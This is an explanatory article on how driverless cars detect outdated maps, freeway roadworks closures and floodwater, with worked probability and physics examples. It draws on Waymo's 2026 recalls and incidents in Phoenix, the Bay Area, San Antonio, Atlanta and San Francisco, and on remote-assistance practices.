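A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because nearly all of the map is correct. Suppose that 1 road segment in 10,000 differs from the map, and that a detector catches 95% of the changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged segments. Over a million segments, the results would be:

| | Segments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
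| Changed | 100 | 95 |
| Unchanged | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, so after one alarm the chance of a real change is about 1%.

A second alarm from an independent source changes this a great deal. Of the 95 real changes, it would confirm about 90. Of the 9,999 false alarms, it would repeat about 100. The chance of a real change is now

90 ÷ (90 + 100) = about 47%.

A third independent alarm would raise it to nearly 99%.

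The figure of 1 in 10,000 is in a realistic range. Lambert and Hays divided city maps into squares 30 metres across and estimated that about 5.5 in every 100,000 squares a car meets contain a changed lane or crosswalk. At that rate, a car meets one of these squares roughly every 540 kilometres. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would have about 1,100 encounters daily, many of them with the same few changes. The rate varies a lot by place. Over five months, nearly 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

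However, the detectors of 2021 were far less accurate than a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. With their 67% hit rate and 22% false-alarm rate, and at the measured rate of change, only about one alarm in 6,000 would indicate a real change. It would take nine independent alarms in a row to make a change more likely than not.

### Why the next camera frame is not a second opinion

If the shadow of a railing looks like a lane line in one picture, it will usually look like one in the next, so alarms from consecutive pictures are not independent evidence that the road has changed. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second can produce three alarms in 0.15 seconds. If the software treated them as independent, it would rate a change as almost certain before the car had moved three metres.

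If a false alarm repeats in the next frame 90% of the time and a correct alarm repeats 98% of the time, a second alarm raises the chance of a real change from 0.94% to only 1.02%, because the second frame mostly contains the same information as the first.

Better confirmation comes from a source that would not make the same mistake. A shadow that causes errors in a camera would not affect a laser scanner in the same way, although a wrong estimate of the car's position would cause errors in both. A robotaxi coming the other way has a different view and different lighting, but probably runs the same software. Human drivers' behaviour is also evidence. If five cars in a row leave a mapped lane at the same point, something is probably in the way.

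The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common map errors are at that location. If one in ten segments beyond roadworks signs differs from the map and the car has just passed such a sign, a single alarm from the same detector means a 91% chance that the map is wrong. Software that ignores the sign and uses the citywide average will be far too slow to treat the alarm as real.

### Slowing down before the car is sure

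A car can decide whether to take a precaution without first confirming that the map is wrong, by comparing the precaution's drawbacks with the harm it might prevent.

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over a 100-metre segment costs about five seconds. Call that a cost of 1, and suppose that driving at full speed into a real change costs 1,000 on average, since most cases end harmlessly but a few end in a serious crash. If slowing down prevents that harm, it is worthwhile whenever

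chance of a real change × 1,000 > 1,

which means any chance above 0.1%. One alarm from the better detector gives nearly 1%, so the car should slow down even though the alarm is about 99% likely to be false.

Stopping in a live lane is riskier than slowing down. If it costs 100 on the same scale, the chance of a real change has to exceed 10%. One alarm is not enough, but two independent ones are. The car can therefore slow down at the first alarm and use the extra time to look for better evidence. (All of these costs are invented, and a real operator would have to justify its own.)

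If false alarms are frequent enough, even mild precautions become unacceptable. With false alarms on 1% of 100-metre segments, the car slows needlessly about once every 10 kilometres, which few passengers would mind. At 22%, it would slow every 450 metres, and drivers behind it would have to keep braking. By the calculation above, an alarm with a 1 in 6,000 chance of being right does not justify slowing down.

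### Correcting the map for every car

A single car may wrongly detect a change, so a server usually combines reports from several cars before correcting the map for the whole fleet.

This is harder than taking an average. In Du and colleagues' method, the server averages new measurements of a line with its old position, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. That works well for refining the position of a line that has not moved. But suppose the old position was accurate to 10 centimetres, and three cars now report, each to within 20 centimetres, that the line is half a metre to the left. The weighted average moves the line only 21 centimetres, which puts it between the old paint and the new. The server has to recognise that the old line is outdated and delete it before calculating the new position.

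*CleanMAP* (2025) merges shifted and newly added lane lines from its most reliable local maps into an existing HD map. Such an update could permanently replace the old layout, so it makes sense to require strong evidence first.

Temporary closures call for a different rule, in which a single credible report can be enough to issue a warning. The warning makes cars slow down or take another street, which does little harm if the report is wrong. NHTSA (2026) reports that Waymo had updated its map in a similar way for floods by 20 April 2026, as part of an interim remedy.

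Removing a closure from the map needs more care than adding one, because a mistaken removal could send cars towards workers. It is also harder to check, because if the whole fleet avoids a closed street, no car will detect that it has reopened. The operator can ask the highway authority, or have cars scan the street as they pass the end of it. Letting the closure lapse on a fixed date is simpler, but roadworks often overrun, so the first car to return after that date should approach slowly.

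### Closed freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Freeway roadworks put people on foot near fast traffic, and crews often set them up at night and clear them before morning. A map made the previous week will not show them unless someone has added the scheduled work.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes the zones as "pre-planned". Somebody therefore knew about the closures in advance, and Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away without relying on cameras to read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its awareness of closures.

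On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active roadworks. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a point where several lanes merged. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

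The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. The report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy in one sentence, and an amended version of 2 July gave more detail. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

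The calculation above supports precautions such as slowing down when the car "may be" in a construction zone. If a worker steps out, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop from 105 km/h but only 12 metres from 40 km/h, not counting reaction time.

### Missing a closure, or seeing it and going in anyway

Waymo said the defect occurred because its cars failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. The two failures look the same from outside, because the car drives between two cones either way. But they arise in different parts of the software, so fixing one may not fix the other.

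Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lorry is merging into the car's lane and the lane alongside is closed. Staying behind the lorry means braking hard, to which the planner assigns a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for entering the other lane is the estimated chance that it is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

| | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | What the car does |
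|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software works properly | 95% | 20 | 19 | Brakes |
| Closure not recognised | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | Enters |
| Lorry ranked too high | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Enters |

Engineers can check the closure probability that the car recorded just before it changed lane to tell whether it needs better perception or a higher penalty for entering a closed lane. If the probability was low, the car did not recognise the closure and needs better perception. Doubling the penalty would only raise the expected penalty for entering from 0.4 to 0.8, and the car would still go in. If the probability was close to 1, the car recognised the closure but ranked the lorry too high, so the penalty has to rise, and even perfect cameras would not help.

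The Phoenix failures count as unrecognised closures, because Waymo reports that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo gives both causes but does not say which cars each one affected.

A car may miss a closure because it detects every cone but not the line they form. If cones stand 15 metres apart, a planner that treats each one as a separate obstacle will find a clear path between them. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports a more general point from Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who told a television station that an automated car can identify everything on the road and still fail to understand the context.

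The penalty for entering a closed lane should also be finite, so that the planner can still use the lane as an escape route. If a vehicle has stopped ahead and the closed lane is empty, moving into it may save lives. The car must not then continue at speed in the closed lane.

A car can also recognise a temporary instruction and then lose track of it. In a separate recall in November, Waymo addressed a collision that occurred after a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same could happen at a lane closure when a lorry passes in front of the cones. The car should keep treating the lane as closed until it has positive evidence that the lane has reopened.

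### The November incidents and the California ban

The June remedy did not end the problem. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

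On 6 November, Waymo made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes the change as a narrowing of where the cars could operate. This can work only where the operator knows about the closure. If a closure is missing from the operator's data or starts early, the car still has to recognise the cones.

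On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing without a driver on the state's freeways. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets but kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

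Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole fleet, and includes a newer generation of the ADS that the June recall did not cover. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, in addition to the three on 9 November. By 30 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. CBS News reports that the DMV will lift its ban only after Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

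None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. That is somewhat reassuring, but 11 incidents are too few to show that driving through roadworks is safe, and crews may just have been lucky that nobody was standing in the closed lane at the time. The figures also do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so its cars may have met more closures in the autumn than in the spring. A rate, such as closed lanes entered per thousand encountered, would allow a comparison.

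The cars still encounter cones on city streets, where Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. Lower speeds give them more time to stop there. But a planner that fails to recognise a closed lane on a freeway may also fail to recognise one outside a school, so the operator needs to check for the same fault on slower roads before treating the freeway ban as a sufficient precaution.

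## Recognising floodwater and missing bridges, and refusing to enter

A flood may close a road with no cones or other warning except the water itself, so the ADS has to recognise the water, judge whether the car can cross it, and stop in time if the car can't cross or the ADS can't tell. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater ahead and slowed down but still drove in, and the water swept it into a creek.

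### Why sensors struggle with water

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by timing the light that returns from a surface. Dry tarmac is rough and scatters some of the light back to the scanner. Calm water acts more like a mirror, and light that strikes it at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the car.

The laws of reflection give the size of the loss. For a scanner 2 metres above calm, level water:

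| Distance to the water | Light reflected away from the car |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 81% |
| 30 m | 66% |
| 10 m | 31% |

The rest of the light enters the water, where it has to reach the road, scatter and pass back out through the surface. At 60 metres, 19% gets in and at most 19% of the returning light gets out, so even if the water is perfectly clear, the scanner receives less than 4% of what a dry road would return and may record nothing. Some scanners use 1,550-nanometre light, which water absorbs almost completely within a few millimetres.

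The light that does come back can give a false position. A beam may bounce off the water, hit a wall beyond it and return by the same route. The scanner can't detect the bend in the path, so it records the wall as a point below the road. A flooded underpass can look like a clear road or a hole, depending on how the software treats missing and misplaced points.

Floodwater appears in camera images as a flat surface, often the same grey or brown as wet tarmac. Clues include lane lines that end abruptly, kerbs that disappear, reflections of trees, and the wakes of other vehicles, but darkness and heavy rain hide many of them.

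A polarising filter can help a camera detect water because water reflects light that vibrates horizontally more strongly than light that vibrates vertically. At 10 metres, water reflects 41% of the horizontally vibrating light and 20% of the vertically vibrating light, a difference a camera could pick up easily. At 60 metres, the figures are 86% and 76%, so the contrast is weaker at the distance where a fast car most needs it.

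Engineers can also train a neural network on pictures of flooded roads. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, expects Waymo to need a lot more driving data and simulation for this, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Pictures alone will not be enough because, although anyone can label the wet area in a picture, labelling the water's depth requires a measurement taken at the scene.

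### Working out the depth

Muddy water 15 centimetres deep can look exactly like muddy water 1.5 metres deep, so the car has to infer the depth from what is visible above the surface.

A car can estimate the depth of floodwater using an HD map that stores the height of the road. Still water is level, so if the water's edge lies at a point where the mapped road is 40 centimetres higher than the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom is 40 centimetres deep. The car has to locate the edge accurately, because on a 2% slope an error of 5 metres changes the estimated depth by 10 centimetres. The estimate will also be wrong if the road under the water is gone, and the method works poorly for water pouring over a bridge, because that water is not level.

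Other vehicles provide a second way to measure the water's depth. A typical car wheel with its tyre is about 65 centimetres across, so water up to the middle of the wheel is a little over 30 centimetres deep. This estimate applies only to the path the other vehicle took, since the next lane may be lower. Some low crossings also have a post marked with depths, which a camera can read if the car is close enough.

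The ADS can estimate how fast the water is flowing by tracking leaves and branches from one camera frame to the next. A branch moving at 1.5 metres per second is a much stronger warning than the depth alone.

### How much water it takes to move a car

Suppose a car has a mass of 2,200 kilograms and a floor area of 7.5 square metres, and that no water leaks in. Once the water reaches the underside, every further 10 centimetres displaces 0.75 cubic metres, which takes 750 kilograms of load off the tyres. The car floats when the water has risen

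2,200 ÷ 750 × 10 cm = 29 cm

above the underside. If the underside is 17 centimetres above the road, the water is then 46 centimetres deep, about knee height for an adult. A real car leaks and will eventually settle again, but by then it may be in the creek.

Flowing water can move the car sooner, because the tyres lose grip while the water pushes on more of the body. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical car, side-on to the flow, with a body 4.5 metres long, a drag coefficient of 1.2 and tyres that can resist a sideways push of 0.3 times the load on them.

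| Depth of water | Load left on the tyres | Flow that pushes the car sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 22 cm | 1,825 kg | 6.3 m/s |
| 32 cm | 1,075 kg | 2.8 m/s |
| 42 cm | 325 kg | 1.2 m/s |

An extra 20 centimetres of water reduces the flow speed needed to move a car from well above most people's running pace to walking pace. The first row is too optimistic because the calculation leaves out the push of the water on the wheels. In very fast water, a depth of 15 centimetres can make a small car unstable.

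*Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* (Water Research Laboratory, 2017) reports from physical tests that a vehicle is more likely to lose traction and wash away once the water reaches its body, and that a flow reaching only the wheels is generally safer. The height of a car's underside is therefore a natural starting point for its depth limit.

Australian engineers often set limits on depth multiplied by flow speed. Melbourne Water's *Floodway safety criteria*, which cover roads that also serve as flood channels, allow an average of 0.30 square metres per second in dips and 0.35 on crests. Suppose a creek crosses a dip at an average depth of 25 centimetres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second:

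0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

This is over the limit, so the car should not cross. By the rough calculation above, the tyres would still hold at that depth and speed, but the limit leaves room for surges, potholes and lighter cars. The laboratory likewise found its test vehicles more stable than implied by the thresholds that planners commonly take from *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles* (Shand, 2011). Elsewhere, the Water Research Laboratory lists those thresholds as draft interim criteria for stationary vehicles, so they do not cover a car that is steering, braking or dropping a wheel over a hidden edge.

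Designers should check flood-depth limits for roads against the car before using them in an automated driving system (ADS). Melbourne Water allows an average depth of up to 60 centimetres in a dip if the flow is slow enough, but the 2,200-kilogram car would have floated at 46 centimetres.

### Deciding 62 metres before the edge

At 40 mph, the speed limit on the road in San Antonio, a car travels 17.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs

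17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9² ÷ (2 × 3) = 62 metres

to stop. Water hides the road surface most effectively at about this distance.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 mph | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 37 m |
| 40 mph | 62 m |
| 60 mph | 133 m |

Roads usually slope down to a creek, which lengthens the stopping distance. On a 5% descent, gravity cancels about 0.5 m/s² of the braking, and the stopping distance from 40 mph grows to 73 metres.

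Suppose heavy rain prevents the car from recognising deep water until it is 30 metres away. If the car is travelling at 40 mph and brakes normally, it will still be doing 31 mph when it reaches the water. If it brakes twice as hard, it will enter at 18 mph, and a driver close behind may hit it. To stop within 30 metres under normal braking, it has to approach at no more than 27 mph.

The speed limit in rain should therefore depend on how far away the car can recognise deep water, measured in that kind of rain and light. The operator can restrict the lower limit to roads near places that may flood, so that a storm does not slow cars everywhere.

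### A gap where the bridge should be

A flood can also carry a bridge away, and the gap may be even harder to detect than the water. If five metres of deck are missing and the car's scanner is 2 metres above the road and 60 metres from the near edge, the near edge is 1.91 degrees below the scanner's horizontal and the far edge is 1.76 degrees below it. The gap therefore spans only 0.15 degrees, less than a third of the apparent width of the full moon.

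Scanner lines are commonly about 0.1 to 0.4 degrees apart. At a spacing of 0.15 degrees, roughly one line falls in the gap, but at 0.4 degrees the chance that any line does is only about 37%.

Even a line that falls in the gap shows little of the danger. A beam that just clears the near edge drops only 17 centimetres across the five-metre gap, so it probably hits the broken end of the deck on the far side. The scanner then records a point 17 centimetres below the road, much as it would for a pothole, even though the river could be ten metres down.

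If the lines are 0.15 degrees apart, three of them fall in the gap at 33 metres, which is better evidence. The car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 28 mph or less.

It may be easier to look for missing railings. A railing one metre high spans an angle of nearly one degree at 60 metres, six times that of the gap. If the map contains railings on both sides and the sensors find none, the car has good reason to slow down well before it can make out the gap. This check fails if the deck has collapsed but the railings are still standing, so the ADS also needs positive evidence of a road surface before it drives onto a bridge. It should treat a patch with no laser returns as unknown, even though many such patches will be wet tarmac.

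### San Antonio and recall 26E026

The San Antonio car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo describes the defect as a risk that, on higher-speed roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross.

Slowing down at a puddle makes a car less likely to skim over the surface and lose its grip, and gives its sensors more time to measure the water's depth. Low speed is little protection in deep water, because a car floats at the same depth whether it enters at 15 mph or 40. At a flood, slowing down helps only if the car can still stop before the edge and does so unless it has established that the water is shallow.

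The report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water or the car's estimate of its depth. As with the closed freeway lanes, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the car misjudged the hazard or had a bad rule for responding to it.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The company filed the recall on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation ADS. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for vehicles that share software.

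The interim remedy placed extra limits on driving in certain weather and changed the map. These measures kept cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood but, as Waymo described them, didn't change what a car would do if it met a flood anyway. Engadget called the remedy a software update, which makes it sound more like a repair than it was.

On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not supplied a final remedy and had to file an amended report with one, but set no deadline. By late November, no amended report appeared to be public. Waymo had a software remedy for its June recall over freeway roadworks within about three weeks, although its cars later entered more closed lanes. The remedy for flooded roads may be taking longer because deep water is rarer than roadworks and harder to test safely, but Waymo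 may also have made unannounced progress.

### Atlanta: the water came before the warning

On the afternoon of 20 May, a weather station in Atlanta measured 4.27 inches (108 millimetres) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Videos showed a Waymo with water up to its headlights. Waymo said only one car needed recovery and the storm had delayed "a handful" of others, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One of the newspaper's own journalists was in a Waymo that repeatedly got stuck in water.

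The interim limits had been in force for a month, but they failed because they depended on knowing that a flood was likely. The empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Debris had also clogged the storm drains, which a rainfall forecast would not show.

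An underpass could flood during a single robotaxi trip. The measured rain averaged 54 millimetres an hour, which is 540 cubic metres of water an hour on one hectare of paved ground. If it all runs into an underpass with a floor of 400 square metres and a blocked drain (both invented for this example), the water rises by 1.35 metres an hour, or 2.25 centimetres a minute. It reaches 46 centimetres, the depth at which the example car floats, in about 20 minutes. A robotaxi that sets off on a half-hour trip in light rain could therefore reach an impassable road before anyone has issued an alert.

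Accounts differ on how long the empty car was stranded. Quartz (2026) reports about an hour, while AccuWeather cites a local station's report that somebody drove a Waymo away at about 9 a.m. the next day. The two outlets may be describing different cars.

On 21 May, Waymo said it had stopped its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had had no service since late April, bringing the total to five cities, though Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports six. Smith told TTNews that the pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather".

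### San Francisco: cars that refused and blocked the road

Earlier that month in Austin, a Waymo stopped at water on North Lamar, unlike the San Antonio car. It blocked its lane while human drivers passed easily in the next one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

Several cars did the same in San Francisco on 18 November. At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes on Oak Street had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few usable lanes. Other drivers swerved into deeper water to get round it, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

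Another passenger said his car pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. A small error rate can produce a trip like this. If a car meets 100 harmless patches of water in a storm and wrongly refuses one in ten, it stops ten times.

The city's mayor said that at least five Waymos had stopped on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet. The Oak Street car was blocking traffic some 40 minutes before the suspension, which lasted until the next day.

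Human drivers also had trouble in the storm. Firefighters rescued two people near Alemany and Bayshore boulevards and a woman in San Jose, and two cars ended up under water in Berkeley, according to CBS News' *Heavy rain causes flooding in San Francisco Bay Area*. None of the reports from that day describes a Waymo washing away. Stopping on Oak Street was a nuisance and a danger to others, but it was a less serious failure than the one in San Antonio.

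### Forecasts, gauges and closed crossings

An operator can keep most cars away from floods before the cars' sensors have to detect water, but each method misses some floods.

| Defence | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts and alerts | Clears whole districts in advance | Sudden storms, burst water mains |
| Water-level gauges | Measure the actual creek | Places without a gauge, and rises between readings |
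| A list of low crossings | Needs no live data | Blocked drains on ordinary streets |
| Closures sent to every car | Protect all later cars within seconds | The first car to arrive |
| A rule against unknown depth | Works with no warning at all | Water that the car fails to detect |

Forecasts work best when the operator responds by stopping service completely. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 18 November 2026, it only reduced the fleet at first, and cars got stuck. Before the next storms, it stopped the service completely, saying this would keep routes clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times. But some people left without a robotaxi will drive through the storm themselves.

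No forecast covers a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how its cars would respond to one.

A gauge measures the water itself, but its readings go out of date. If a creek rises 3 centimetres a minute and the gauge reports every 10 minutes, the water can rise 30 centimetres above the last reading, which is enough to lift a car off the road. The operator has to close the crossing while the reading is still at least 30 centimetres below the danger level, or pay for more frequent readings.

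Low crossings are the easiest places to list, because the map already contains the height of the road. The operator can mark every underpass, dip and creek bridge, and route cars round them whenever heavy rain begins. A fleet spread over a city can help detect when that happens by measuring rain street by street. But a list of creeks and underpasses may not include places like Oak Street, where water came up through manholes.

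When one car finds a flood, the operator can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet, as it would for unannounced roadworks. Barmann relays a report that several Waymos had stalled on Oak Street, so either the others received no such closure or they were already there. The first car to return should confirm that the road is intact and clear, because the water may have undermined the tarmac or left mud and branches.

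### A firm rule for unknown depth

Even with all these measures, some car will be the first to reach a flood that nobody predicted. The ADS then needs a rule that does not depend on the map or the forecast. One such rule might be to stay out of water unless its greatest plausible depth is below the car's limit, the road surface underneath is known to exist, and the water is not flowing fast across the road.

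The car must base its decision on the greatest depth the water could plausibly have. Suppose the limit is 15 centimetres, just below the car's underside. If the car estimates 8 centimetres with an error of up to 5, the water could be 13 centimetres deep, and the car may cross slowly. If it estimates 12 centimetres with an error of up to 10, the water could be 22 centimetres deep, and the car must stop, even though the estimate itself is under the limit. If the car has no estimate, it must always stop.

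A planner that weighs every hazard by its expected harm can wrongly choose to drive into floodwater. If the ADS puts the chance of deep water at 1% because floods are rare, it may give the delay of a detour more weight than the risk. But that 1% is an average over ordinary days, and the chance is far higher during storms, when most deep floods occur. A firm limit on depth prevents a poor probability estimate from sending an occupied car into a creek.

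The main objection to a rule against entering water of unknown depth is that it would stop the fleet in every heavy shower. The remedy is to make depth estimates more precise, so that fewer puddles count as unknown. If a line of cars is passing through water that barely covers the bottom of their tyres, an automated driving system that measures the waterline on those tyres has good evidence that the lane is passable. It should not enter just because other people are driving in, since some of them have taller vehicles and others will need rescuing.

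### When stopping blocks the only way through

On Oak Street, the Waymo's refusal moved some of the risk onto other drivers. Suppose a stopped car blocks the shallowest lane for 30 minutes, 10 vehicles a minute go round it through deeper water, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling. The expected number of stalled cars is

10 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3.

If the robotaxi had a 5% chance of stalling in the shallow lane, crossing would lead to far fewer stalled cars, even allowing for the chance that it broke down there and blocked the lane itself. (All of these figures are invented, though half an hour is about how long remote staff took to move another Waymo that day.)

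That argument holds only where the worst likely outcome is a stalled car. At a creek crossing, passengers could drown, and avoiding a delay to the traffic behind does not justify that risk. An operator could reasonably let its cars enter slightly deeper water on a flat city street, where there is no current and nowhere to be swept to, than at a crossing with a drop beside it. It should set both limits in advance and keep them below the height of the car's underside.

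The car can often avoid the choice by deciding earlier. If it recognises the water from 60 metres away, it may still be able to turn into a side street or pull in at the kerb, but if it creeps up to the edge before refusing, it has traffic behind it and no room to turn. The planner should therefore decide at the last junction before a possible flood, and turn off there if the depth is still unknown.

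A car that has to stop in the lane should leave itself space to reverse and keep watching the water. In the underpass example, the level rises by 2.25 centimetres a minute. On a 5% slope, the water's edge then advances 45 centimetres a minute and reaches a car parked five metres away in 11 minutes. On a 2% slope, the water reaches the car in less than five minutes. If a queue has formed behind the car by then, the car cannot back away until somebody persuades the other drivers to move.

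## Getting help from remote staff, rescuers and passengers

A driverless car trapped between rising water and traffic needs outside help or help from its passengers. A remote worker can suggest a way out, a passenger can open a door, and a fire crew can push the car aside. Each may need electricity, a radio link or instructions prepared in advance.

### What happens after the car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Markey's office published that letter together with replies from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. The companies describe broadly the same process:

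1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. Waymo's cars sometimes do this even when they could confidently carry on.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent. At Waymo, this has to be someone with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent examines the scene. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the ADS intends to do. Motional's staff get the outside cameras and a proposed plan, but no pictures or sound from the cabin.
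4. The agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path, for example two lane changes to get round a blocked kerb.
5. The ADS compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

The ADS stays in charge throughout. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

The final check works well against physical obstacles. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

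Remote help can fail when the agent gets a fact wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, US accident investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The road past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake.

Floodwater poses the same problem, because an agent looking at a camera image cannot measure the depth of muddy water any better than the car can. The ADS should therefore also apply its depth limit to remote suggestions. An agent could point out a dry lane that the car has missed, but should not be able to send the car into water of unknown depth.

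### Staffing and response times

Waymo says its remote staff answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no worst case. An average from ordinary days is a poor guide to response times on a night like the San Francisco blackout, when requests came in faster than staff could handle them.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any one time for its 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing.

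Outsiders can't judge whether 70 is enough without knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its cars have become better at driving around such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of sessions has fallen.

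Working hours also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. A storm may well arrive late in a shift, so an operator should know whether its agents make more mistakes then.

Several companies say their vehicles can reach safety without an answer from remote staff. An Aurora lorry, for example, would pull off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without guidance. The objection is fair for a car on a flooded street surrounded by traffic.

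### Why delay matters more in remote driving

Waymo reports a median network delay of 150 milliseconds each way between its cars and its American remote centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case is 500. Zoox's worst case is 333 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Ed Markey no figures.

Markey's office considers these differences a safety risk, although it concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. If an agent needs 10 seconds to answer a question, the whole exchange takes 10.3 seconds from Arizona and 10.5 from the Philippines. The extra 0.2 seconds hardly matters as long as the ADS is steering and braking.

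The same delay is dangerous in remote driving because the operator steers by an outdated image and the car moves further before the command arrives. The table does not include the operator's reaction time.

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 seconds | Distance covered in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 40 mph | 5.4 m | 8.9 m |

Tesla's staff can remotely nudge a car a short way forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. They can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this can get a badly placed car moved without waiting for somebody to reach it.

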